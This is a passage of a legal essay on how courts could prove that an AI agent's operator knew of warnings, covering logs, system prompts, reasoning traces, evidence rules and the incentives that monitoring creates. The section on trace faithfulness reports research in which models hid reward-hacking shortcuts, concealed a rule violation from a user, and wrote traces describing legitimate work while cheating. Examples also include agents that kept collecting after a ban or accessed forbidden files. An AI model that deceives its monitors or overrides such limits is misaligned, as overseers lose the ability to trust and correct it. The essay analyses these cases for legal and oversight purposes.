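| Imputing the agent's apparent intent to the operator | Willful | Willful |

A retailer would want the last approach, and Gervais and Nay's argument could support it if a court considered only the one episode. But this approach treats a careful operator as harshly as a careless one because of a single sentence, which may be acceptable for compensation but is hard to defend for punishment. Theories that consider how the operator set up and supervised its agent avoid this result. Except for Bant's, though, they can mostly be used to show only carelessness or recklessness, which isn't enough under a statute that requires knowledge.

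Most of the disagreement disappears once an employee reads the log and lets the agent keep collecting, because the retailer no longer needs a theory about the software's state of mind.

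## What logs, system prompts and written reasoning can prove

An operator rarely admits that it knew of an objection, so a retailer usually has to prove that knowledge from records. An AI agent produces far more records than an employee does, but most of them describe the software. If the rule requires knowledge, the retailer needs a record that connects a person to the warning.

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
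|---|---|---|
| Delivery record | That the operator received a warning, and when | Nobody may have opened it |
| Activity log | What the agent did before and after the warning | Nobody may have been watching |
| Access record | Which account opened the letter or the log | Software may have used the account |
| System prompt | What its author wanted or feared | May be boilerplate or exaggeration |
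| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote before it acted | May not be why it acted |

### Receipt, continuation and access

A courier's signature or a mail server entry can prove when a letter arrived. That is enough to establish notice, but proving actual knowledge requires further evidence.

An activity log shows what the agent kept doing after the warning. In the earlier example of an agent that copied 10 photographs before a letter and 30 after it, the time stamps separate the two groups, which affects the maximum award. The times need care because many computers keep logs in Coordinated Universal Time, so something an agent did at 8 p.m. in Los Angeles appears under the next day's date.

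A log can also contain text that never reached the model. The software around a model often downloads a whole web page but passes on only the main text, dropping the footer to save space. If the log contains the downloaded page, it will include any notice in the footer, even though the model never received it. An expert would have to compare the page with the model's actual input.

Access records are usually the best evidence of what a person knew. Suppose they show that the engineer opened the agent's log at 10:12 on day 2, went to the lines containing the retailer's notice, and typed "stop" at 10:15. The engineer could hardly claim to have stopped the agent just to free up a server. If the engineer had instead opened a log of 40,000 lines and searched it for the word "error", the records would be much weaker evidence that the engineer had seen the notice.

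If a company lawyer uses an AI assistant to sort email, the assistant may open the retailer's letter to summarize it, and the mailbox may then mark the letter as read even if the lawyer never opened it. The retailer would then have to find out whether the lawyer saw the summary. A one-line summary that a retailer objects to the company's price collection would be enough to tell the lawyer about the objection.

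### The prompt in *Capconvert v. Brown*

People write system prompts to instruct software, usually without expecting a judge to read them. The apparent prompt in *Capconvert* describes its ban on opening the former employer's files as "the most important rule you have". According to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, the next sentence begins "You violated it on February 26th, 2026" and states that the violation nearly destroyed Brown's career.

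Brown can argue that the prompt was a sincere effort to comply, because someone who wanted agents to use a former employer's files would have no reason to forbid it so forcefully. The argument is stronger if the file's history shows that he wrote the prompt right after the incident, before he expected a judge to see it. If he wrote it after lawyers were involved, he may have done so partly to appear compliant.

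Capconvert can treat the same words as an admission. They record that an agent broke the rule on a particular date, which implies that the rule already existed and that a written instruction had failed to enforce it. If Brown wrote them before the restraining order, he had good reason to doubt that typing "Stop working" would be enough to comply with the order.

Both readings can be true, since a person can want an agent to stay out of some files and also know that it has already been in them. The prompt therefore helps Brown if the rule requires purpose, because it suggests he did not want the access, but hurts him if the rule requires recklessness, because it suggests he knew of the risk.

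The prompt may also be inaccurate. People exaggerate in prompts, and some invent past failures, because they hope dramatic language will make a model comply. Another bot alledgedly disputed that the access happened, but its denial is weak evidence unless it had records to check, because a language model asked about the past can produce a plausible answer either way. If Brown learned of the incident only from an agent's own account, his accusation has the same weakness. The access records of the system that stored the files would be much better evidence of what happened on February 26.

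A line in a system prompt telling an agent to obey all applicable laws proves little, particularly if the operator copied it from a template. An instruction to skip pages with legal terms is more revealing, because it could be the deliberate avoidance that willful blindness requires. Changes to a prompt can be even more informative. If someone at the operator added "ignore access warnings" the day after the retailer's letter arrived, the edit history would record both the decision and its date.

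### Whether a trace explains what the agent did

The price-collecting agent wrote in its reasoning trace that it understood the site's ban and would continue anyway. Those words may not describe how the model arrived at its next step.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to observe, so researchers look for inconsistencies. For instance, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different justification each time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another method from earlier work, which is to cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

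*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, measured how often models mentioned a hint inserted into a multiple-choice question when the hint had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time, and R1 19%.

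Those models are now old. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than non-reasoning models did. Chua and Evans caution that their tasks were artificial and measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

Training can also make a trace less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, which earn a high score without properly completing the task. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did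 not expose the reasoning to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

A reasoning trace can be misleading as well as incomplete. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat on tasks while their traces described solving them legitimately. This happened when training included a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behavior.

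OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that a trace can be useful without being fully faithful, as long as it helps people identify particular things about the model's conduct, such as whether it will cause harm. A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, gives an example. In its trace, the model identified a rule in its system prompt and a way to comply, but it broke the rule anyway and concealed the violation in its answer to the user. The trace clearly showed the violation, which someone reading only the answer would have missed.

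Courts should therefore give more weight to what a trace mentions than to what it omits. If the agent's trace refers to the retailer's ban, the notice almost certainly reached the model, but the operator can't infer from the ban's absence that the model missed it. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer in Anthropic's tests, about 75% of the traces didn't mention the hint. An expert should also find out whether the developer's training put similar pressure on the model's reasoning, and whether the log contains the original trace or a summary. Some developers give customers only summaries, which another model may have written.

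The faithfulness of a trace matters much less once a person has read it. An engineer who reads "This site forbids automated access" in the trace has learned of the objection, even if those words don't explain the agent's behavior. Similarly, an engineer who gets a tip from an unreliable colleague may doubt it, but can no longer claim to have been unaware of the possibility.

### Hearsay and authentication

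A record has to be admissible before it can prove anything at trial. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a digital tack to show where officers had arrested a man near the Mexican border. The Ninth Circuit held that the tack was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from coordinates, but that it would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labeled it by hand. By the same reasoning, an agent's automatic record of the pages it opened is not hearsay, but an engineer's typed comment about those pages may be.

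Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that courts have been confused about machine output, treating it variously as hearsay, as a physical object and as part of a human expert's method. An agent's log illustrates the problem because it may mix automatic entries, human commands, text from a website and sentences that a model wrote. A court has to consider each of these separately.

The notice from the retailer's site is probably admissible to show what the agent received, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the notice was correct. To use it as proof of the operator's state of mind, the retailer also needs evidence that the operator saw it, which an access record could provide. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written for the federal judiciary's rulemakers, that a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind is relevant only if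 that person heard it.

Capconvert can use the sentence about February 26 against Brown if he wrote or adopted it, since a party's own statements are not hearsay when the other side offers them. Brown would have a harder time using the prompt in his own defense. The hearsay exception for statements of present intent should let him show that he wanted agents to stay away from the files. But that exception does not cover a statement of memory offered to prove that the remembered event happened, so he could not rely on it to prove his version of what the agent did.

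Jeffrey Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements. He argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Treating AI statements like another person's would subject them to hearsay's established exclusions and exceptions. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule fit AI poorly, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

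If Bellin's proposal were adopted, the retailer might try to get the AI agent's trace admitted under the rule for statements by an opposing party's employees and agents. The judge would then have to decide whether software is an "agent" under that rule, a question agency law has so far avoided by limiting the word to persons. The retailer could still offer the trace only to show what the software generated before it continued, which would not require treating the trace as true.

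The retailer must also authenticate the log, by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the retailer claims it is. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record accurately, so a live witness is often unnecessary. Furman stresses that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* argues that this wording conflates authentication with reliability, but it also reports a warning from the committee's own reporter that repealing the provision could cause problems for simple machine records.

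A log is usually plain text, so anyone can edit it, with or without AI. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence fabricated by generative AI but has not proposed adopting it. Under the draft, someone alleging a fake would first need evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with deepfakes. Comparing the operator's copy of a log with the developer's or the retailer's server records is a simpler protection, since a forger would have trouble changing all of them.

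### Proposed Rule 707

Expert witnesses must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would apply the same standards to such output. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment on the first draft ended in February 2026, and in June the judiciary's Standing Committee sent the rule back for more work.

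The first draft applied to "machine-generated" evidence, except the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. The American Association for Justice objected that it might impose expert standards on location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The redraft in Furman's report is limited to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

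The committee planned to hear from technology experts at a symposium in October 2026. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the committee to consider whether anyone can properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The rule may never be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

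Even if Rule 707 takes effect, it should not apply to most of an agent's log. A witness needs no expertise to report a list of pages and times, and the retailer offers the log as part of what the agent did, not as an expert's opinion about the website. The rule would matter if the retailer gave millions of log entries to an AI system and offered the system's conclusion that the operator's staff must have known about the notice. A judge should be wary of that conclusion even without the rule. The retailer can use AI to find the important entries and then show the jury the entries themselves.

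### Lost logs

A party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. A cease-and-desist letter that threatens a lawsuit usually triggers this duty, so the same letter can both warn an operator about its agent and oblige it to keep the agent's records. The test is objective, so leaving the letter unopened might not postpone the duty.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic information that a party should have kept is lost because the party did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm. The judge can impose the most severe measures, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

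Suppose the operator's system deletes logs after 30 days, and nobody stops the deletions after the retailer's letter arrives. By the time the retailer sues, the trace from day 1 is gone. A judge could let the retailer tell the jury about the loss, or make the operator pay for an expert to reconstruct the agent's activity from the retailer's server records. The judge could tell the jury to assume that the trace was damaging only if someone at the operator had wanted it to disappear. If a lawyer read the letter and told the engineers to let the deletions continue, the judge could infer that intent.

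An agent may also delete its own files while tidying up, which again raises the problem of attributing intent to software. The deletion alone would not show that any person meant to hide evidence, though the operator's failure to keep a separate copy could still be unreasonable. Rule 37(e) also does not cover information that was never recorded, because nothing has been lost, although a statute may require the operator to keep logs.

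The developer may still have a copy of a conversation that a user has deleted. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users chose to delete. The publishers wanted evidence that users were obtaining their articles through ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to people who were not involved in the lawsuit. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new logs ended in September 2025.

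OpenAI was the defendant in that case. A developer that is not a party to the retailer's lawsuit generally has no duty to keep an operator's logs until it receives a subpoena, and it may routinely delete them after a short time.

### Privilege

Some of the best evidence of what an operator knew may be in conversations with its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a retailer can usually find out when a lawyer received the letter even if it can't read what the lawyer told the engineers. The operator can disclose the advice to show that it believed in good faith that the collecting was lawful, but it would then normally have to disclose related advice too, including any warning that the retailer might be right.

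People increasingly ask chatbots legal questions. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents about his possible defense and later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the documents. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had told him to use Claude.

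A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material from ChatGPT. The judge treated the material as work product and ChatGPT as a tool, so using it was not like disclosing the material to an opponent. The cases differ partly because a plaintiff without a lawyer has to prepare the case alone, but the judges also disagreed about whether typing something into a chatbot is more like telling another person or writing in a notebook.

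If the operator's engineer asks a public chatbot on day 2, "Can we keep collecting prices after this letter?", the question shows that the engineer knew about the letter. Under *Heppner*, the retailer has a good chance of obtaining that question. The same question to the operator's lawyer would probably be privileged.

### The records from day 0 to day 5

In the price-collecting example, most of the records that could settle the operator's state of mind are ordinary. The history of the scheduled job might show that the engineer who typed "stop" on day 2 had created the nightly job a week earlier, which would make it hard for the engineer to claim not to have known about it. Messages between employees on day 5 might show whether someone deleted the job because of the retailer's letter or because of a large computing bill.

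| Day | Likely record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mail-server entry for the retailer's letter | The operator had notice | Whether anyone opened the letter |
| 1 | Log containing the site's notice, and the agent's trace | The notice reached the model and the agent continued | Whether any person knew, and why the agent continued |
| 2 | The typed "stop" and the engineer's access record | Someone tried to end the activity | Whether the engineer had seen the notice or remembered the nightly job |
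| 3 and 4 | Logs of the nightly sessions, and access records for the letter | Collecting continued, perhaps after a lawyer had opened the letter | Whether the lawyer knew that the agent was still running |
| 5 | Record of the job's deletion, and employees' messages | Someone had found the job | When they found it, and whether they knew of the objection |

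## What the rules reward in agent design and monitoring

If a company owes more once somebody there knows about a wrong, it can save money by making sure nobody finds out. An operator creates much of the evidence a plaintiff needs if its staff open every letter and check every log, but may pay only ordinary damages for the same conduct if they do neither. Patent lawyers have faced this problem for decades, and many have advised their clients to stay ignorant.

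### Engineers told not to read patents

Judges usually increase patent damages only if the infringer knew about the patent, so companies have told engineers not to read patents. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik 2021) collects statements about how common this is. The National Research Council wrote in 2004 that fear of willfulness claims had led to a practice of deliberately not learning about patents. In 2009 the head of a computer-industry association wrote that companies' patent lawyers routinely discouraged engineers from reading them, or even forbade it.

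In a survey by the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, 37% of electronics and software researchers said they had been instructed not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School. Concern about willful infringement was lower in biotechnology and chemistry. Such instructions do not prove much about what researchers do, though, and fear of liability seems to deter few of them overall.

Ignorance of patents may not save companies much money. Sandrik studied 260 decisions on willfulness from 2010 to 2020. Judges considered increasing the damages in 110 of them, did so in 70 and tripled the damages in only 16. They increased damages in all 20 cases where the infringer had wanted to harm the patent owner and in none of the six where they thought the infringer had acted in good faith. Sandrik concludes that reading patents does not by itself lead to higher damages. *Willful Blindness*, a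 guide for in-house lawyers from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, argues that a policy against reviewing patents fails to minimize the rare risk of increased damages and raises the more common risk of ordinary damages.

These figures probably understate the appeal of ignorance. As Sandrik acknowledges, they don't show how often the threat of triple damages raised the price of a settlement. They also leave out companies that nobody could accuse of willfulness because they knew nothing. And courts found willfulness in 64.9% of the decisions after *Halo*, up from 37.1% before it.

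Some judges have become impatient with companies that tell employees not to read patents, though other courts have been more forgiving. In *Motiva v. Sony* (2019), a patent owner alleged that the electronics maker HTC had told its employees not to review other companies' patents. Judge Rodney Gilstrap held that this was plausibly willful blindness and refused to dismiss the claim. A company in his court may therefore face legal risk whether it lets its engineers read patents or forbids them to.

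Ignoring patents is easier to excuse than ignoring warnings, because patents are numerous and mostly hard to understand, while a cease-and-desist letter is addressed to the company and describes something it can check. But companies are tempted to avoid learning about problems whenever an investigation might produce bad news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of forensic investigations to keep them from becoming evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, expects fear of lawsuits to discourage developers of the most advanced AI models from investigating and disclosing new risks.

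### When monitoring pays

Suppose a statute sets damages at $500 for each violation and triples them if the violation was willful. A company receives a warning about its AI agent. If nobody monitors the agent, it will commit 100 more violations, and there is a probability b that a court will find them willful. The company's expected cost is:

$50,000 × (1 + 2b)

It owes $50,000 whatever the court finds, plus another $100,000 if the court finds willfulness.

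The company could instead spend $60,000 on monitoring, which would stop the agent after 10 violations. Its employees would then know about the warning and the violations. If the court therefore treats all 10 as willful, they cost $1,500 each, or $15,000, and the total with monitoring is $75,000. Monitoring is cheaper only if b is more than 0.25.

The legal rule largely determines b. If the plaintiff must prove that someone at the company actually knew, and nobody opened the letter or the log, b might be 0.1. The company would then expect to pay $60,000 without monitoring, $15,000 less than with it. If the rule treats delivery of a warning as knowledge, a courier's receipt is nearly enough to prove willfulness, and b is close to 1. The company would then expect to pay about $150,000 without monitoring, twice as much as with it. *In re Campion* comes close to such a rule for creditors, since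 a creditor that has forgotten a bankruptcy notice still counts as knowing of it.

The calculation is too simple in several ways. For one, it treats b as fixed, but b also depends on why the company didn't monitor. If a manager reads the warning, works out that ignorance is cheaper and says so in an email, the plaintiff can use that email as strong evidence. Even without the email, switching off an existing alert could be willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, although merely declining to buy monitoring probably would not be.

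The calculation also assumes that somebody always sues. If the chance of a lawsuit is only 40%, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay at most $60,000, even if b is 1, while monitoring would cost it $66,000. Below a chance of about 44%, monitoring isn't worthwhile at these prices, whatever the finding on willfulness. Many people who receive a few unwanted calls or lose a few photographs never sue.

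Another assumption is that a company that monitors pays triple for the last 10 violations. A judge might decide that a company that was busy fixing the problem had not acted willfully. The total would then be $65,000, and monitoring would pay if b were more than 0.15. But the assumption that monitoring stops the agent after 10 violations may be optimistic. Kolt's doubts about monitoring very fast systems apply here, because an agent could commit all 100 violations before anyone read the first alert.

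The price of monitoring matters at least as much as the law. Suppose the company could pay someone $10,000 to read the legal mailbox and stop the agent when necessary, with the same result. The total would be $25,000, less than the $50,000 it would owe even if no court found willfulness. Getting legal letters read is usually this inexpensive, and it saves money under almost any rule. The incentive not to know is strongest when finding out is expensive, such as when an operator would have to review millions of log entries.

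Whether society should want the monitoring depends on how much harm each violation does. If each actually does $500 of harm, the company would be spending $60,000 to prevent $45,000 of harm, and a rule that sets b near 1 would still push it to do so. If each does $1,000 of harm, monitoring prevents $90,000 of harm and is clearly worthwhile.

The agent may also respond to the warning on its own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent AI agents adjust to legal penalties they learn about while operating, provided the penalties would affect their goals, and it offers an interactive simulation to persuade skeptics. If reading the warning led the agent to commit 40 violations instead of 100, monitoring would never be worth its cost, because the company could owe at most $60,000. An operator would be unwise to rely on this, because the price-collecting agent in the earlier example read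 the retailer's notice and carried on.

### How the rules affect design

Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, an operator has a reason to delete logs quickly or record as little as possible. An unread log doesn't prove that anyone knew about a problem, but it can show that a person could have found it in a few minutes. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes measuring willful blindness with a score for how easily and reliably a company could have confirmed a fact from its own systems. The score is close to 1 if a compliance officer could have confirmed the fact with one simple query.

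The measure is a reasonable way to compare companies with good records. But a company with searchable logs would score worse than one with messy logs, so the measure could discourage the record-keeping it depends on. It also gives less weight than *Global-Tech* does to whether the company deliberately acted to stay ignorant.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer that trains a model on documents describing a risk should not be able to claim ignorance of that risk. This rule would remove some of the benefit of deleting logs. But developers train nearly every language model on texts about copyright and privacy, so the rule would attribute much the same general knowledge to all of them. It would not help prove that any of them knew about a particular retailer's objection.

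Logs can also help an operator. If its agent paused at 499 notices and missed one, the operator needs the log to prove it. An operator is usually better off keeping the log for years where knowledge doesn't affect liability, or where the issue is whether the operator took reasonable care.

A staffed address for warnings has a similar effect. If only actual knowledge counts, a company gains that knowledge when an employee reads a warning, so it may be tempted to have no address at all. If delivery is enough, the warning counts against the company even if nobody reads it, so the company might as well have someone read it. Copyright law goes further by making a registered contact a condition of the safe harbor for hosts.

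The address is only useful if the employee can act on the messages it receives. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that companies preparing for the EU's AI Act point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It says that real evidence would include a named reviewer with authority to make decisions, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalating problems. A mailbox that one lawyer checks, with no connection to the engineers, would not meet that standard.

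Under contempt law, a company has to show that it took all reasonable steps, which is a strong reason to have a stop control that reaches scheduled jobs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched a platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it. This kind of control doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys.

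Rules about knowledge are less helpful because they can reward having a poor stop button. An operator that knew of an objection but didn't stop its agent can say that it tried if the button was unreliable, but has no excuse if the button worked well. The effect on developers can be worse. Vicarious copyright liability depends partly on whether the defendant could supervise the infringer, so a developer that builds a remote stop for its customers' agents helps plaintiffs prove that part of their case.

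An agent that identifies itself lets a website owner warn the company that runs it. This helps the owner, but once warned, the company can no longer claim ignorance, and it often loses access because the website can block the agent. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser attracts fewer warnings. But if the company adopted that disguise after an objection, a court may treat it as proof that the company knew it was unwelcome.

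Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that would link each agent to a legal person. If the registry included an address for warnings, the retailer would not have to guess whether to write to the operator or the developer. A registry would do little about people who run unregistered agents, who may be the ones the retailer most wants to reach.

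Cooley points out that after *Amazon v. Perplexity*, developers also have a reason, at least under the anti-hacking statutes, to route an agent's requests through the user's machine. This design can have technical benefits, such as keeping passwords on the user's device, but it doesn't make a company more likely to respond to a warning. A developer could ignore every warning letter and still benefit from the design, while a more careful competitor that ran its agents on its own servers would be exposed to liability.

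### Alternative rules

Legislatures could reduce the reward for ignorance by making liability depend less on knowledge. The table shows how several rules would apply to the invented company, assuming that b is 0.2 and that each violation causes $500 of harm.

| Rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple damages if a person knew | $70,000 | $75,000 | Don't monitor |
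| Triple damages once a warning arrives | $150,000 | $75,000 | Monitor |
| Strict liability at $500 a violation | $50,000 | $65,000 | Don't monitor |
| Negligence | $0 | $60,000 | Don't monitor |
| Deadline, then triple damages | $135,000 | $60,000 | Monitor |
| Safe harbor for stopping promptly | $70,000 | $60,000 | Monitor |

Under the deadline rule, a company owes nothing for the first 10 violations, which fall within the time allowed, and $1,500 for each later one. Under the safe harbor, it owes nothing for the first 10 if it stops promptly; otherwise, the ordinary rule on willfulness applies.

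Under strict liability, ignorance is no defense, because the company pays the same whatever its employees knew. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) add that only strict liability makes a company consider the full cost of its activities when it decides how much to do, which for an operator means how many agents to run. They think strict liability works well if employees do as they are told. If employees might disobey, the law must also give the company a reason to police them. Strict liability may fail to do this, because finding and reporting wrongdoing makes the company more likely to have to pay. Agents that sometimes depart from their instructions create the same problem.

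De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use an economic model to reach the related conclusion that making operators liable for an AI system's errors can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. In the table, strict liability at $500 does not lead operators to monitor. A higher amount would, but Blycha and colleagues warn that operators may stop using agents if they can't manage or insure the risk. That may be a fair result for a dangerous agent, but it would be a considerable loss if the agent were harmless.

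Under negligence, the company pays if a reasonable company would have found the problem, so it can't avoid liability by leaving letters unopened. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable to anyone who uses agents. But the court has to decide how much monitoring was reasonable, which can require expensive experts. In the table, monitoring costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the company is not negligent and the victims get nothing. Even when monitoring is worthwhile, a careful company doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may run too many agents.

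Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime. Plaintiffs could take such a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Developers would then benefit less from not keeping records, because plaintiffs would no longer need them. The proposal seems better suited to an agent that breaks into a computer than to one that collects prices from a public page.

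A fixed deadline is simple, and nobody has to find out who read what. Telemarketers already have one for honoring opt-outs. But no single period suits every agent. One hour might be reasonable for a company whose agent sends thousands of messages a day, but it would be harsh for someone who runs an agent at home and is asleep when the warning arrives. A statute could set different periods for different harms, as California has done for robotaxis, though that would be more complicated.

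A safe harbor rewards a company for learning about a problem and acting on it. In the table, it lowers the value of b at which monitoring becomes worthwhile from 0.25 to 0.10. Courts may be moving slightly in this direction without a statute. Frankfurt Kurnit concludes from the early decisions after *Cox* that a platform with an active compliance program is in a better position than one that does nothing. But companies may do only the minimum needed to qualify for a safe harbor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* opposes granting certified companies blanket immunity, which it considers a cruder substitute for liability insurance.

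Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine high penalties for employees' wrongs with large reductions for companies that monitored, investigated and reported them. Even a company that did all three would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a $500 harm with a one-in-four chance of detection would cost it $2,000. This gives the company a reason both to look for problems and to run fewer risky agents. Arlen and Kraakman thought the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, which already reduced penalties for good compliance, did not do this well enough.

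The size of the basic penalty matters too. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh firm-wide penalties might discourage monitoring in professional firms such as accountancies, contrary to the usual view that they encourage it. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that large damages in private lawsuits can also attract frivolous claims.

### Obeying baseless warnings

Any rule that makes it expensive to ignore a valid warning also gives operators a reason to obey invalid ones. Suppose the operator would lose $20,000 of business by obeying the retailer's warning. If ignoring a valid warning costs $150,000, the operator expects to save money by obeying any warning that it thinks has more than about a 13% chance of being valid. If ignoring a valid warning costs only $50,000, that threshold rises to 40%.

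An operator under the stricter rule would therefore stop its agent because of a letter it thought was 85% likely to be wrong. Competitors could exploit this, and so could a company that wanted to keep journalists or researchers from collecting embarrassing information. Shoppers who relied on the agent to compare prices would also lose out, with no say in the decision. Penalties for false warnings help only if operators are willing to sue, and an operator that has lost $20,000 may decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble.

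One compromise would be to let an operator avoid triple damages by replying promptly with a named employee's reasons for thinking the warning is wrong. If the employee was wrong, the operator would still owe ordinary damages. This would give the operator a reason to read the warning without requiring it to obey. Some companies would send the same excuse to everyone, so courts would have to check that the reply addressed the particular warning.

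### Compulsory logs

A legislature can also require companies to keep evidence. The EU's AI Act does this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires "providers", roughly the developers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

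The European Commission's *Article 26* gives "deployers", roughly the operators, the same six-month minimum. It also requires them to monitor the system and put competent people in charge of overseeing it, which addresses the problem of logs that nobody reads. If deployers have "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Under that wording, a deployer can't avoid this duty just by showing that it had reached no conclusion.

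None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but Cooley (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponing them entered into force on July 27. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

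Even when the duties apply, they will miss many disputes about warnings. An agent that only collects prices is probably not high-risk, and a retailer's commercial objection is not a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Six months may also be too short, since copyright owners in the United States have three years to sue. Keeping records for longer would cost more and would mean holding more personal information about people who never agreed to it.

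The Act's requirements are also weakest in the cases where it matters most to have evidence of what people knew. Under Article 12, only certain systems that recognize people from a distance by their faces or other physical features must log who checked their results. The operator of a hiring agent could comply by recording everything the agent did, without recording whether anyone had checked the results.

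A more ambitious proposal for the most advanced AI, published in the American Law Institute's ALI Adviser, would give government bodies or neutral outside experts the power to investigate risks. It calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects because liability discourages developers from investigating those risks themselves. Outside investigators have no reason to avoid bad news about a developer. They would be too expensive for an ordinary dispute over a price list, but could be worthwhile for a model that millions of agents use, where one fault might cause the same harm in many places.
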